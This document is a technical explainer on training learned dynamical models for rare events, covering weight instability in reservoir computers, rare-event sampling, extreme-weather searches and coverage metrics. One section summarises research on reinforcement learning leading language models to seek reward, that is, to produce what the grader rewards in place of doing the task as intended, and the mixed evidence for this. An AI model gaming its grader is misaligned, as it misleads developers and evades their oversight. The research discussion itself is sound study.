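Nobody knows q in advance. One way to judge it is to fit a simple correction to one rare event and apply it to another. If most of the error disappears, the two events share a few missing numbers. If the correction helps only with the event used to fit it, the model probably needs more events.

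### How more trajectories can make a forecast explode

Adding accurate data can also make a model worse. In *How more data can hurt*, Zhang, Roque dos Santos and Cornelius trained next-generation reservoir computers on the pendulum above three magnets, with noise-free data and the exact formulas for the magnets' pull. Each model predicts the next state as

x(t+1) = x(t) + W g(t)

where g(t) lists terms calculated from the current and previous states, and training chooses the weights W. With 10 training trajectories, the model predicted the wrong magnet for 23 percent of starting points. With 100, it was wrong for 18 percent. With 1,000, every forecast ran off to infinity.

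The problem appeared only when the model ran on its own output. Its error in predicting a single step kept falling with more data, even on a dense grid of states chosen independently of the training set, so overfitting does not seem to be the cause.

A model of this form resembles a numerical *integrator*, a recipe for stepping an equation forward in time. A standard recipe, the two-step Adams–Bashforth method, multiplies the current rate of change by 3/2 and the previous one by −1/2. For the pendulum's friction, −0.2 times the velocity, that gives a weight of −0.30 on the current velocity and 0.10 on the previous one. The trained models used very different weights:

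| Training trajectories | Weight on current velocity | Weight on previous velocity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.30 | −1.50 | −0.20 |
| 100 | 13.93 | −14.16 | −0.23 |
| 1,000 | 109.56 | −109.98 | −0.42 |

Such large weights can fit the data because the time step is only 0.01. The velocity hardly changes from one step to the next, so two large weights of opposite sign nearly cancel, and small changes in the other weights can offset what remains. A least-squares problem like this is *ill-conditioned*, meaning that very different weights fit almost equally well.

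The cancellation fails once the model makes errors of its own. Leaving out the forces and friction, the two large weights contribute

v(t+1) = v(t) + Δt × w[v(t) − v(t−1)]

where Δt is the time step and w the size of the weights. If the forecast's error is e(t), then

e(t+1) − e(t) = wΔt × [e(t) − e(t−1)].

Each step multiplies the change in the error by wΔt. With 100 trajectories this factor is 0.14, so a disturbance dies out almost at once. With 1,000 it is 1.1, so after 100 steps the disturbance is nearly 14,000 times larger. This simplified equation becomes unstable when w exceeds 1/Δt = 100, which lies between the two fitted values of w.

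The problem never appears in the training data because each pair of current and previous states there comes from a real trajectory. A forecast can contain pairs that no real pendulum would produce. The additional trajectories started from new points, so they added diversity as well as volume, but none of them contained such pairs.

The weights grew because the penalty on large weights stayed fixed while the data increased. Training minimizes

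(sum of squared errors over all trajectories) + λ × (sum of squared weights)

and with 100 times as many trajectories, the first term counts about 100 times as much relative to the second. For a weight that the data determine only weakly, penalized least squares gives approximately

w = w₀N/(N + N₀)

where N is the number of trajectories, w₀ is the weight without a penalty and N₀ is proportional to λ. With w₀ = 450 and N₀ = 3,100, this gives 1.4, 14 and 110 for the three training sets, close to the weights in the table.

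The first remedy is to increase the penalty in proportion to N. N₀ then grows with N, and w stays constant. In the experiments, this prevented the breakdown at large N as long as λ was in a suitable range. When λ was one millionth, the models were unstable with any amount of data, and when it was 100, the penalty was so strong that it harmed accuracy.

The second remedy is to add a little random noise to the current and previous states during training while keeping the correct next step as the target. The noise stops the two velocities from being near copies, so large opposite weights cause large errors. It also exposes the model to states slightly off the true trajectories and trains it to return to them. A fixed amount of noise can work for any amount of data, but it has to be chosen carefully. Noise of up to 0.00008 in each variable was too weak to prevent the breakdown, while noise of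 up to 0.0001 prevented it and gave the lowest error. Accuracy fell quickly with more noise than that.

Removing the previous state from the model also eliminated the instability, but made the forecasts poor. Ordinary reservoir computers have other settings that help keep them stable, so the result doesn't mean every learned dynamical model will become unstable as its training set grows.

### Faulty readings in a rare regime

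The pendulum data were perfect, but readings from rare regimes are often among the least reliable. During a large flood, for example, hydrologists may have to estimate the flow from the water level, using a curve fitted mostly to smaller flows. Reference calculations can fail too. DFT produced usable results for only three of the 11 snapshots that Wong and Yang took from a simulation with one of their models.

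A faulty reading does more damage the higher its leverage. Let H be the leverage of a reading in the training set, a number between 0 and 1. In a least-squares fit, an error of δ in that reading moves the fitted value there by Hδ and adds only (1 − H)δ to the residual. An average reading among the 10,000 in the cubic example has an H of 0.0002, so nearly all of its error shows up in the residual, whereas the lone reading at x = 2 has an H of about 0.999996 and passes nearly all of its error to the model. With m equally reliable readings at x = 2, each has an H of about 1/m, so an error in one of ten moves the fit there by only about a tenth as much as the same error in a lone reading.

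When a condition is rare, even a low labelling error rate can make a large share of its examples false. Suppose 10,000 frames of the hallway pendulum include 100 of hard swings, and the software mislabels half a percent of the gentle frames as hard. That adds about 50 false examples, so a third of the frames labelled hard are wrong. If real hard swings need a correction of 1 degree and the mislabelled frames need none, a model that learns one correction for everything labelled hard will settle on about 0.67 degrees. Giving the frames labelled hard more weight doesn't help, because it increases the weight of the false ones equally.

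Automatic outlier removal may make matters worse. In the cubic example, the common values of x have a standard deviation of 0.058, so x = 2 is about 35 standard deviations from their average. Almost any filter based on distance from the average would discard this reading, the most useful in the dataset. Training methods that limit the effect of large errors have a similar drawback, since a real event the model has never seen also produces a large error. A repeated measurement, a second sensor or a physical law such as conservation of energy gives better grounds for rejecting a reading.

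### A model too small for both regimes

Even correct rare data can harm a model that is too simple to fit both regimes. Suppose someone models the pull of gravity on the pendulum, sin θ, as kθ, with one adjustable number k. The common data are spread evenly within 10 degrees of vertical, and every rare reading is at 2 radians, or about 115 degrees, where the true pull is 0.909. Least squares gives:

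| Rare share of the data | k | Predicted pull at 2 radians | Error in the period of gentle swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.997 | 1.99 | almost none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.976 | 1.95 | 1% too long |
| 1% | 0.564 | 1.13 | 33% too long |
| 10% | 0.467 | 0.93 | 46% too long |

The period is proportional to 1/√k, so a model that timed gentle swings accurately becomes useless for timekeeping when only 1 percent of its data come from hard swings. These rare readings have disproportionate influence because each one, at 2 radians, has about 400 times the squared angle of a typical common reading.

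Adding a cubic term resolves most of this conflict, because the linear term can fit the gentle swings while the cubic term bends the curve down at 2 radians. Before adding rare data, modellers should check that the model can fit both regimes when trained on plenty of each. If it can't, they can enlarge it, use a separate model for each regime, or decide which regime matters more.

### When variety favours an unwanted strategy

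Varied training data usually helps a learned dynamical model because it favours rules that hold everywhere over shortcuts that work in one place. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, the strategy that works everywhere may be one its developers don't want. A language model could learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that, instead of doing each task as intended. This strategy, called *reward-seeking*, can succeed in many different environments.

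*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, at a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. If a fixed number of training steps is spread over 100 environments instead of one, a trick that works in only one environment gets a hundredth of the reinforcement, while a strategy that works in all of them gets as much as before. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety allows reward-seeking to dominate even if it starts out very rare.

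Training can also make a trait more common when the trait has no effect on the reward. In a small simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), such a trait became more common when it tended to accompany rewarded actions, and less common when it tended to accompany poor ones. If none of the available actions showed the trait, training could not change how common it was.

The evidence that training makes language models seek reward is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions of one OpenAI model sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Both experiments compared models from different stages of training, so neither tested whether more varied environments make reward-seeking more likely.

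## How to obtain observations of rare regimes

The simplest way to observe a rare regime is to keep recording until it occurs. If an event has probability p in each independent sample, observing k events takes k/p samples on average. A heat wave with a 1 percent chance each summer takes an average of 1,000 summers to occur ten times, and a century has a 37 percent chance of containing none. Even ten events give only a rough estimate of how common the heat wave is, because the typical relative error with k events is about 1/√k, which is 32 percent for ten.

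Researchers can get data on rare regimes sooner by choosing what to observe. For linear systems, they can calculate good inputs, as described earlier. The methods below also work for nonlinear systems.

### Selecting from a large archive

An archive may already contain many extremes among tens of thousands of ordinary observations. Champenois and Sapsis (2025), in *What are the most informative data points for predicting extreme events?*, give each observation a score:

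score(x) = σ²(x) × p_x(x) / p_y(ŷ(x))

Here ŷ(x) is the model's prediction of one chosen quantity, such as the temperature in Paris, and σ²(x) is the model's uncertainty about it. The densities p_x and p_y measure how common the input and the predicted output are. The score is high when the model's uncertainty is large, the predicted output is rare and the input is common.

Two inputs that lead to the same extreme temperature have the same output density p_y. If one is a hundred times as common as the other and the model's predictions for both are equally uncertain, the common one scores a hundred times higher. When there is only one input variable and the output always rises with it, the input's rarity cancels out and p_x/p_y equals the slope of the output. For y = x³ the slope is 12 at x = 2 and 0.03 at x = 0.1, so x = 2 gets 400 times the weight, however rare it is.

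The method needs an archive of inputs with known outputs, and proceeds as follows:

1. Train two copies of the model on a few random observations, starting from different random weights.
2. Take the disagreement between the copies as the uncertainty, and estimate p_x and p_y. With large inputs such as weather maps, estimate p_x from a compressed version.
3. Add the observations with the highest scores to the training set, retrain, and repeat.

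Champenois and Sapsis trained a network to correct a coarse climate simulation, using a small set of selected global snapshots. They chose up to 750 snapshots from an archive of 29,200, or 2.6 percent, and made a separate selection for the temperature in Paris, the humidity in Ankara and a global temperature pattern. In each case, the network reproduced the frequency of extreme values better than one trained on the same number of random snapshots. Its mean squared error was similar for temperature and worse for humidity.

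The measure of success compares only how often each value occurs, so a network could score well while predicting heat on the wrong days. The reference was the output of the same network trained on the whole archive. The test therefore shows that a small selection can partly replace a large archive, but it couldn't have shown that the selection works better.

Observations selected for one quantity may be poor for another. After 310 selections for humidity in Ankara, 96 percent of the chosen snapshots belonged to a weather pattern that makes up 14 percent of the archive. The best selection criterion also depends on the purpose. If someone needs only the probability of exceeding a fixed level, such as the height of a dyke, the best criterion concentrates on inputs that bring the output close to that level, according to *Optimal criteria and their asymptotic form for data selection* (2021).

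### Choosing new simulations with the same score

Researchers can also use the score to choose inputs for new simulations or experiments. Pickering, Guth and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering and forecasting extreme events via active learning in neural operators*, began with three runs of a simple pandemic model. After about 50 more runs, their networks closely reproduced the true distribution of infections. The method ignored one set of infection rates that led to very many infections because those rates were so unlikely. This saves effort when estimating frequencies but could mislead someone looking for the worst case.

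They also predicted rogue waves from 20 numbers that describe the initial state of the water. As data accumulated, networks trained on inputs chosen using the score kept improving, while those trained on inputs chosen in other ways got worse.

Researchers disagree about what happens when the first few runs contain no extremes. Pickering and colleagues report that their method found extremes anyway. *Extreme Event Aware ($\eta$-) Learning* (2025) argues that the search is then random, and so inefficient, until it finds one. Both can be right, since a random search may succeed quickly when there are few inputs or the extreme region is large.

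*Generating Unprecedented Extreme Scenarios with Limited Data* (Chang, 2025) describes a way to generate extremes without having observed any. During training, the modeller forces the model's output to follow prescribed statistics for extreme values. These statistics may come from other evidence or from assumptions, and the generated extremes are only as trustworthy as the statistics are.

### Starting short simulations between common states

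Some rare events are crossings from one common state to another. Simulations can show how likely a crossing is even if no single simulation completes one.

Suppose a ball moves between positions 0 and 5. At each step it moves down one position with probability 0.9 and up one with probability 0.1, and it stops at either end. From position 1, it reaches 5 before 0 only once in 7,381 runs. Let q(x) be the probability of reaching 5 first from position x, known as the *committor*. It has to equal its own average one step later:

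q(x) = 0.9q(x − 1) + 0.1q(x + 1)

with q(0) = 0 and q(5) = 1. Someone who doesn't know the step probabilities can estimate them by simulating 1,000 single steps from each of the four middle positions. These 4,000 steps are enough to estimate q(1) to within about 20 percent. Complete runs from position 1 would need more than 200,000 steps for the same precision, because they seldom get far. In 4,000 steps, they would visit position 4 only about four times.

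*Predicting rare events using neural networks and short-trajectory data* (Strahan, Finkel and colleagues, 2022) uses a neural network to apply this idea to systems with many variables. The method requires definitions of the two end states, A and B, and a simulator that can start in any chosen state.

1. Choose starting states, including seldom-visited ones, and run two short simulations from each.
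2. Train the network so that its value at each starting state matches the average of its values where the simulations end. Fix the value at 0 in A and 1 in B.
3. Find the regions where the mismatch is largest, start more simulations there, and train again.

The second simulation from each state keeps random variation from inflating the measured mismatch. The output is the probability of reaching B first from any state, and a similar calculation gives the expected warning time.

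Strahan and colleagues tested how the choice of starting states affects accuracy, using a particle that moves randomly over a landscape with three low points. When the starting states were concentrated in the low points, the network could not find a good solution, however long the simulations ran. Spreading the starting states more evenly greatly improved the result, because they then also covered the informative regions between the low points, where the particle spends little time.

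They then applied the method to a 75-variable model of the winds that circle the Arctic in winter. The wind pattern takes more than 1,000 days on average to switch from strong to weak, but ten-day simulations were enough to estimate the probability of a switch accurately. However, the final dataset had 270,000 pairs of simulations, or 5.4 million simulated days, while the single long simulation used to check the answer covered 500,000 days. This test therefore shows no saving in total computation, although the short simulations can run in parallel.

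The method also needs a few variables that show where to add simulations, and a poor choice could make it miss an important region. Most observational records are unsuitable because two natural trajectories rarely start from the same state.

### Copying the promising simulations

*Rare-event sampling* runs many simulations in parallel and, at intervals, copies those that seem most likely to produce the rare event and drops others. The difficulty is knowing which simulations to copy. Copying those that are already hot works well for an unusually hot season but fails for a week-long heat wave, because today's temperature is a poor predictor of the weather two weeks later.

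In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) instead use an AI weather forecast to choose the simulations. They call the method AI+RES and tested it on PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model. They trained the AI model on 100 simulated years of PlaSim. The target was the average temperature over France or the US Midwest in the week from 1 August.

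1. Start 400 PlaSim simulations on 2 July from almost identical states.
2. Ten days before the target week, make 100 AI forecasts from each simulation and average the temperatures they predict for that week.
3. Copy simulations with hot forecasts and drop others, keeping the total at 400. Disturb the copies slightly so that they drift apart.
4. Repeat the selection five days later and again on 1 August, then run PlaSim to the end of the week.

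The output is a collection of simulated heat waves, each with a weight that corrects for the copying. If a simulation has score V, it receives copies in proportion to e^V on average, and each copy counts in proportion to e^(−V). After one selection among N simulations,

probability of a heat wave = (w/N) × (sum of e^(−V) over the simulations that have one)

where w is the average of e^V before the selection. A simulation that receives four copies on average therefore contributes copies that count a quarter each. In the first selection, a forecast one standard deviation hotter than average earned about five times as many copies as an average one.

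Lancelin and colleagues checked the results against 50,000 ordinary PlaSim simulations. With 400 simulations, AI+RES accurately estimated the temperatures of heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years. The same number of ordinary simulations gave accurate estimates only for heat waves up to about as rare as once in 50 years. When they used the current temperature to choose which simulations to copy, the estimates levelled off for heat waves rarer than about once in 100 years, falsely suggesting an upper limit on their temperatures.

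One measure of the speed-up is how many ordinary simulations would be needed to produce as many extremes. For once-in-10,000-years heat waves, it exceeded 100. On average, 400 ordinary simulations contain 0.04 such events, so with a speed-up of 100, the same number of simulations run with the method would contain about four. Another measure is how much the method reduced uncertainty in the estimated probabilities. By that measure, the speed-up again exceeded 100 for the Midwest, but for France it peaked at 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest events.

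These figures leave out the computation needed for the AI model, which was trained on 100 years of data, more than twice the roughly 40 simulated years that the 400 simulations covered. A "year" here also means a rerun of the same summer from the same state on 2 July. For France, that state had led to the hottest target week in the training data. Copies share part of their history, so four heat waves from copied simulations may carry less information than four independent ones. In the Midwest, the diversity of the simulations dropped quickly for events rarer than once in 1,000 years.

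### Searching backwards from an extreme

A researcher can also specify an extreme outcome and look for a small change to past weather that would have produced it. Hakim and Agrawal (2026) did this in *Gray Swan Factory*, whose title refers to plausible extremes that have not yet occurred. They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with a learned component, to try to turn ordinary Atlantic hurricanes into storms like Sandy, which made an unusual turn west in 2012 and struck the US East Coast.

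The search needs a real starting state, a target and a model whose output can be differentiated with respect to its input. It minimizes

J = (h − g)² + α × (average squared change to the starting state) + noise penalty

where h measures the forecast pressure at the place where Sandy came ashore, g is a very low target value and α limits how far the starting state may move from the real one.

1. Run the forecast and calculate J.
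2. Calculate how J would respond to a small change in each number of the starting state.
3. Adjust all these numbers slightly to lower J, and repeat 1,000 times.

For Hurricane Fiona in 2022, the model's ordinary two-day forecast put the storm near Nova Scotia, with a central pressure of 976 hPa. From the altered starting state, the storm turned west towards the US coast and deepened to 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. Searches from four other hurricanes ended with central pressures between 922 and 936 hPa. Most of the effect on Fiona came from changes to the surrounding weather, especially a trough in the jet stream that merged with the storm.

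Hakim and Agrawal also made 1,000 random changes of similar average size to Fiona's starting state, and none produced anything close to the altered storm. A rough calculation shows why. If the outcome responds in proportion to the change, a random change to n equally important numbers typically has 1/√n of the effect of the most effective change of the same size, or 1 percent when there are 10,000 numbers.

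The search doesn't estimate how likely the storm is, and the storm's severity depends partly on the user's choice of α. The pressure fell only to 950 hPa with α ten times larger, and to 896 hPa with α at zero. The temperature in the altered trough was near the lowest on record for the time of year, so the storm would at least require unusual conditions.

The model's grid cells were also about 300 kilometres wide, too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane. The real Fiona's pressure was 930 to 935 hPa during those two days, far below the ordinary forecast. A version of the model with cells a quarter as wide produced a similar altered storm, at 929 hPa, but Hakim and Agrawal say the result still needs testing with high-resolution conventional models.

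### Errors in the simulator

A model trained on simulated extremes will tend to learn the simulator's errors. Lancelin and colleagues verified that AI+RES reproduces PlaSim's heat waves, but they did not examine how closely PlaSim's heat waves match real ones.

It matters whether a learned model only chooses the simulations or also produces the weather. In AI+RES, PlaSim produces all the weather. A poor AI forecast makes the sampling less efficient, but the weights prevent it from biasing the probabilities. Lancelin and colleagues also let the AI model simulate 50,000 summers by itself. It produced heat far beyond anything in its training data, but with the wrong frequencies, even for heat waves expected every decade or so. So the fact that a learned model can generate unprecedented extremes is not evidence that they are realistic.

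In the search for a second Sandy, the partly learned model both guides the search and produces the storm. The search may also exploit the model's mistakes, because a starting state from which the model wrongly deepens a storm lowers J just as well as one from which a real storm would deepen.

### Which methods have improved a retrained model

Selecting observations by score has improved retrained models, at least in how well they reproduce the frequency of extremes. Strahan and colleagues also retrained their network as they added short simulations. In a test with a fixed total of 30,000 pairs, choosing the later pairs by mismatch gave more consistent results than spreading all the pairs evenly. However, their network predicts the probability of a crossing, not the system's next state.

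AI+RES and the gradient search have so far only produced samples. Both papers propose training models on these samples, but neither tests this. The study of underground pressures by Rashid and colleagues, described earlier, is encouraging because adding artificially generated extremes improved its networks' performance on other extremes. But the training and test cases came from the same simulator, so the study couldn't reveal errors in the simulator.

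A better input can sometimes replace additional data. In *Mechanism-Aware Ensemble Conditioning for Data-Limited Emulation of Extreme Events*, Thiel, Bello-Rivas and colleagues (2026) ran a group of imperfect, low-compute simulations around each state of a simplified large-scale flow. The spread of the group indicates where small disturbances grow, and they gave this information to a network. On average, the network with this input reproduced how often the flow exceeded high thresholds better than one trained without it on 20 times as much compute-intensive data.

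### Correcting for chosen samples

Adding chosen samples changes how often each condition appears in the training set. If hard swings make up 1 percent of the pendulum's real motion but half of the chosen data, a model that learns frequencies from those data will expect far too many. The standard correction gives each observation the weight

w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

where p is its real probability and q is its probability under the sampling method. Here the weights are 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for hard swings and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for gentle ones. Gao and Karniadakis (2026), in *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation*, use the same ratio to estimate how often a system fails from samples concentrated near failure. Their estimate averages w over all samples, counting it as zero wherever the system doesn't fail. The method needs q to be above zero wherever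 failure is possible, since no weight can restore a case that was never sampled.

A learned dynamical model may not need these weights during training. Choosing observations only by their starting state does not change what follows from each state, so a sufficiently flexible model can learn it without correction. Weighting the training error would also return the hard swings to 1 percent of the total and undo much of the emphasis gained by selecting them. The modeller can train without weights and apply them only when calculating frequencies.

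Choosing observations by their outcome is riskier. Suppose 1 percent of storms that look alike at first become violent, and a researcher keeps every violent storm but only a tenth of the rest. In the resulting data, 0.01/(0.01 + 0.099), or about 9 percent, become violent. A model trained on these data will learn the 9 percent rate unless the researcher gives each nonviolent storm ten times the weight of each violent one.

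The same problem can arise when training on simulations from AI+RES. The weather after each selection develops normally, but the histories of the final survivors are biased towards heat because earlier selections kept them for their hot forecasts. Anyone training on these histories should include the dropped simulations or use the weights. Storms from a gradient search have no known q and therefore no correct weight, so they can't be used to estimate how often such storms occur.

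## Measuring which conditions a training set contains

Before collecting rare observations, researchers have to work out which ones they lack. They can learn much of this from the training set, before testing any model, by counting the conditions it contains, estimating how much it misses and measuring how far a new state lies from the recorded ones.

### Counting episodes in each condition

The first step is to write down the conditions in which people will use the model. Aviation engineers call this the *operational design domain*, a list of variables with the permitted range of each. Under European aviation guidance, developers should use this list when they select, collect and prepare their data, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026).

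The list should contain the variables that determine what the system does next. For the museum pendulum, these might be the size of the swing, the temperature of the bearing (a warm one has less friction) and whether a small motor is running.

Researchers then count the independent *episodes* in each combination, because successive frames are nearly copies of each other. An episode is a stretch of the record that owes little to what came before, such as one storm, or one push and the swinging that follows it. Here is an invented record:

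| Swing | Bearing | Motor | Frames | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | Cold | Off | 900,000 | 600 |
| Gentle | Warm | On | 450,000 | 300 |
| Hard | Cold | On | 3,600 | 12 |
| Hard | Warm | Off | 6,000 | 1 |

The museum has more frames of hard swings with a warm bearing than with a cold one, but all 6,000 warm-bearing frames come from a single push. Four of the eight possible combinations are missing, including a hard swing with a warm bearing and the motor on, when the pendulum might start to spin without end.

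### Checking pairs of conditions

With many variables, nobody can fill every combination. Ten variables with five values each have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. *Combinatorial coverage* makes the task manageable by considering only t variables at a time. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as

t-way coverage = (t-way combinations in the data) / (t-way combinations that are possible).

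For pairs, t is 2. The ten variables form 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, so there are 1,125 to cover, and every episode covers 45 of them. The pendulum has only 12 pairs of conditions, with these numbers of episodes:

| | Cold bearing | Warm bearing | Motor off | Motor on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle swing | 600 | 300 | 600 | 300 |
| Hard swing | 12 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Motor off | 600 | 1 | – | – |
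| Motor on | 12 | 300 | – | – |

Every pair occurs, so two-way coverage is 100 percent, but one episode provides the only example of three of the pairs. Three-way coverage is only 50 percent. If a behaviour needs three conditions at once, as endless spinning might, a table of pairs can look complete even when the training set has no example of that behaviour.

A related score is the share of combinations in a deployment sample that never occur in the training set. If a week in the museum includes five of the three-way combinations and the training set lacks two of them, the score is 0.4.

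*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites an earlier finding that a dataset with greater coverage produced a better model, but *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) notes that other researchers have criticized some uses of coverage measures in deep learning. Measuring coverage also requires dividing continuous variables into bins, and wide bins hide gaps. If a "hard" swing is anything from 60 to 180 degrees, a single swing to 61 degrees makes the whole range count as covered.

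The most serious gap is a variable that nobody listed. Suppose an open door lets in a draught that changes the swing. If the door was sometimes open during recording, researchers may notice that two episodes with the same listed conditions and almost the same starting state soon differ by more than noise can explain, although chaos can also cause this. If the door was always shut, the data contain no trace of the draught, so someone who knows the building has to think of it.

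### Two million rows in a mostly empty table

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, turn the count into a full procedure:

1. Merge variables that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of rain, after checking that this hides nothing important for safety.
2. Work out which variables depend on each other, and whether a physical law or only a statistical pattern connects them.
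3. Remove combinations that can't occur or can't lead to harm.
4. Divide each variable into bins, using narrower ones where small differences matter more.
5. List the combinations without data, run new scenarios to fill them, and repeat.

They tried most of this on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its five variables are the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until the aircraft are closest and the previous advice. Dividing these variables into bins gives 55,296,000 combinations. Stefani and colleagues reduced this to 192,000 by using only one bin each for the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed.

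The existing simulations supplied 1.97 million rows of data but filled only 6,455 combinations, or 3.36 percent of the total. Each filled combination had about 300 rows on average.

They then removed encounters that could not become dangerous. In their scenarios, the other aircraft flies level and the pilot's aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet a minute. With 10 seconds left, the two can therefore come within 100 feet vertically only if they are now less than about 633 feet apart. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart, which is harder to justify because a descending aircraft can start to climb again before the two are closest.

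After the exclusions, 76,416 combinations remained, and the data contained 2,001 of them, or 2.62 percent. The exclusions removed more than two thirds of all the combinations found in the data, so most of the conditions in the data were ones that Stefani and colleagues considered harmless.

Using a single bin for the other aircraft's vertical speed hides another gap in the data's coverage. If the system also has to handle aircraft that climb or descend, vertical speed needs its original 32 bins. That gives 6.1 million combinations, and the same data fill about 0.1 percent of them.

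Stefani and colleagues stress that filling a bin is necessary but not enough for safety. One scenario in a bin shows only that somebody tried the condition, and the model may still behave incorrectly there. Giving every bin equal weight can also direct effort towards conditions that rarely occur.

### Estimating what the record misses

A table can only count the conditions that somebody recorded, so the second step is to estimate how much is missing. If a condition has frequency p, the chance that n independent samples all miss it is

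(1 − p)ⁿ.

FourCastNet's full training record covered 37 years. A storm that strikes a given place once a century on average has a 0.99³⁷ = 0.69 chance of being absent from that place's record. Across 50 places with independent weather, about 34 would have no such storm in their records, but the combined record would contain about 18, which a global model may be able to learn from.

The same formula gives an upper limit on how common an unrecorded condition could be. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

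p = 3/n.

If a condition never occurs in n episodes, its frequency is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. For a storm absent from a 37-year record, the limit is about 8 percent a year, so the record can't rule out a storm that comes about once every 13 years.

This limit applies to one condition that somebody has named in advance. To estimate the combined frequency of all the missing conditions, named or not, statisticians use a method that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while trying to break the Enigma cipher, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. If f₁ is the number of conditions that occur exactly once in n episodes, then

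share of future episodes in unseen conditions ≈ f₁/n.

Suppose 2,000 episodes include 30 conditions that occur exactly once. If we remove each episode in turn, its condition will be missing from the other 1,999 in 30 of the 2,000 cases. About 1.5 percent of future episodes should therefore fall in unseen conditions.

The algebra gives the same result. A condition with frequency p has probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ of occurring exactly once, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected value of f₁/n and p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected missing share. These two amounts are almost equal for a rare condition.

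The 1.5 percent is ten times the 3/n limit for a single condition, which is 0.15 percent here. The two are consistent because the missing share can be spread over many very rare conditions.

In this example, chance variation in a count of about 30 contributes an error of only about 0.3 percentage points. The error can be larger when far more is missing. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/n, which for 2,000 episodes means a typical error of about 1.7 points, more than the estimate itself.

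### How the definition of a condition changes the estimate

Counting frames instead of episodes makes the Good-Turing method fail badly. At ten frames a second, a condition that occurs in only one episode still appears in many frames, so no condition is counted exactly once and the estimate of what is missing is zero.

The result also depends on how finely researchers divide the conditions. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea to conditions that appear fewer than τ times in the data. The researchers first divided recordings of two people wearing motion sensors into 14 activities. When they also divided the recordings by sensor tilt and movement intensity, they got 78 conditions, and a larger share of the data fell in poorly covered ones.

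In another set of recordings, divided still more finely, about 95 percent fell in conditions that occurred fewer than five times. Pal and colleagues got the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and they take the match as evidence of a general problem. The match may reflect little more than how finely they divided each dataset, since the figure would be 100 percent if every admission counted as its own condition.

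They calculated these shares from observed frequencies, which give unseen conditions no weight. The full Good–Turing estimate for conditions that occur fewer than τ times is

(f₁ + 2f₂ + … + τf_τ)/n

where f₂ is the number of conditions that occur twice, and so on. Using observed frequencies leaves out the last term. The published share for "fewer than five" is therefore the Good–Turing estimate for "fewer than four", and the real share is probably somewhat higher.

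A useful definition treats two situations as different conditions only if the model needs separate data for them. Pendulum swings of 20 and 40 degrees may count as one condition for a model with the pendulum equation built in, but a lookup table needs data for each.

### When deployment differs from the past

The formulas (1 − p)ⁿ, 3/n and f₁/n all assume that future episodes are independent draws from the same distribution as the recorded ones. An estimate based on hallway episodes can therefore be good for the hallway but useless for the museum, because the hallway record can't be used to estimate how common the unseen conditions are in the museum. If these conditions account for 1.5 percent of hallway episodes and are 20 times as common in the museum, they account for 30 percent of museum episodes.

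A changing climate causes the same problem over time, because a storm that used to come once a century may become more frequent. Selecting conditions deliberately also breaks the assumption. If an experimenter records every chosen condition exactly twice, f₁ is zero no matter how many other conditions exist.

The best remedy is a small sample from deployment. If 6 of 60 museum episodes fall in conditions that the training set lacks, then an estimated 10 percent of episodes there do, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Researchers who know how often each listed condition occurs in deployment can instead add up the frequencies of those with no training examples, but this total leaves out conditions that nobody listed.

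### Distance from the nearest recorded state

If bins have a boundary at 60 degrees, 59 and 61 degrees count as different conditions, while 61 and 179 count as the same. A third step avoids this problem by measuring how far a new state lies from the training data.

Environmental scientists do this when they use a model to fill in a map between the places where they took samples. In *Predicting into unknown space?* (2020), Meyer and Pebesma put all the variables on a common scale, weight them and calculate a *dissimilarity index*:

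DI = (distance to the nearest training point) / (average distance between training points).

They call the region where the index stays below a threshold the *area of applicability*. Within it, the error measured in cross-validation should hold on average. (Cross-validation repeatedly sets aside part of the data, trains on the rest and tests on the part set aside.) *waywiser* (2023), a paper on software for checking spatial models, gives the threshold as

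Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁)

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the values that a quarter and three quarters of the training points' own indices fall below. If these are 0.1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.6. A place with an index of 0.8 is outside the area, and the model's error there is likely to be greater than the test error. A higher index often goes with a higher error, but it doesn't guarantee one.

*The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) bases each training point's index on its distance to the nearest training point in a different cross-validation fold. For a time series, each episode should stay within one fold. Otherwise the nearest neighbour of almost every frame is the frame before it, and the threshold becomes so small that an ordinary new episode looks unfamiliar. The CAST software also counts how many training points lie within the threshold distance, because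 a single close neighbour may be an isolated or faulty reading.

The weights can also mislead, because they reflect how much each variable mattered to a trained model, and a variable that never changed in training can't have mattered. If the motor was always off, the index may give it no weight, and a state with the motor on will then seem familiar.

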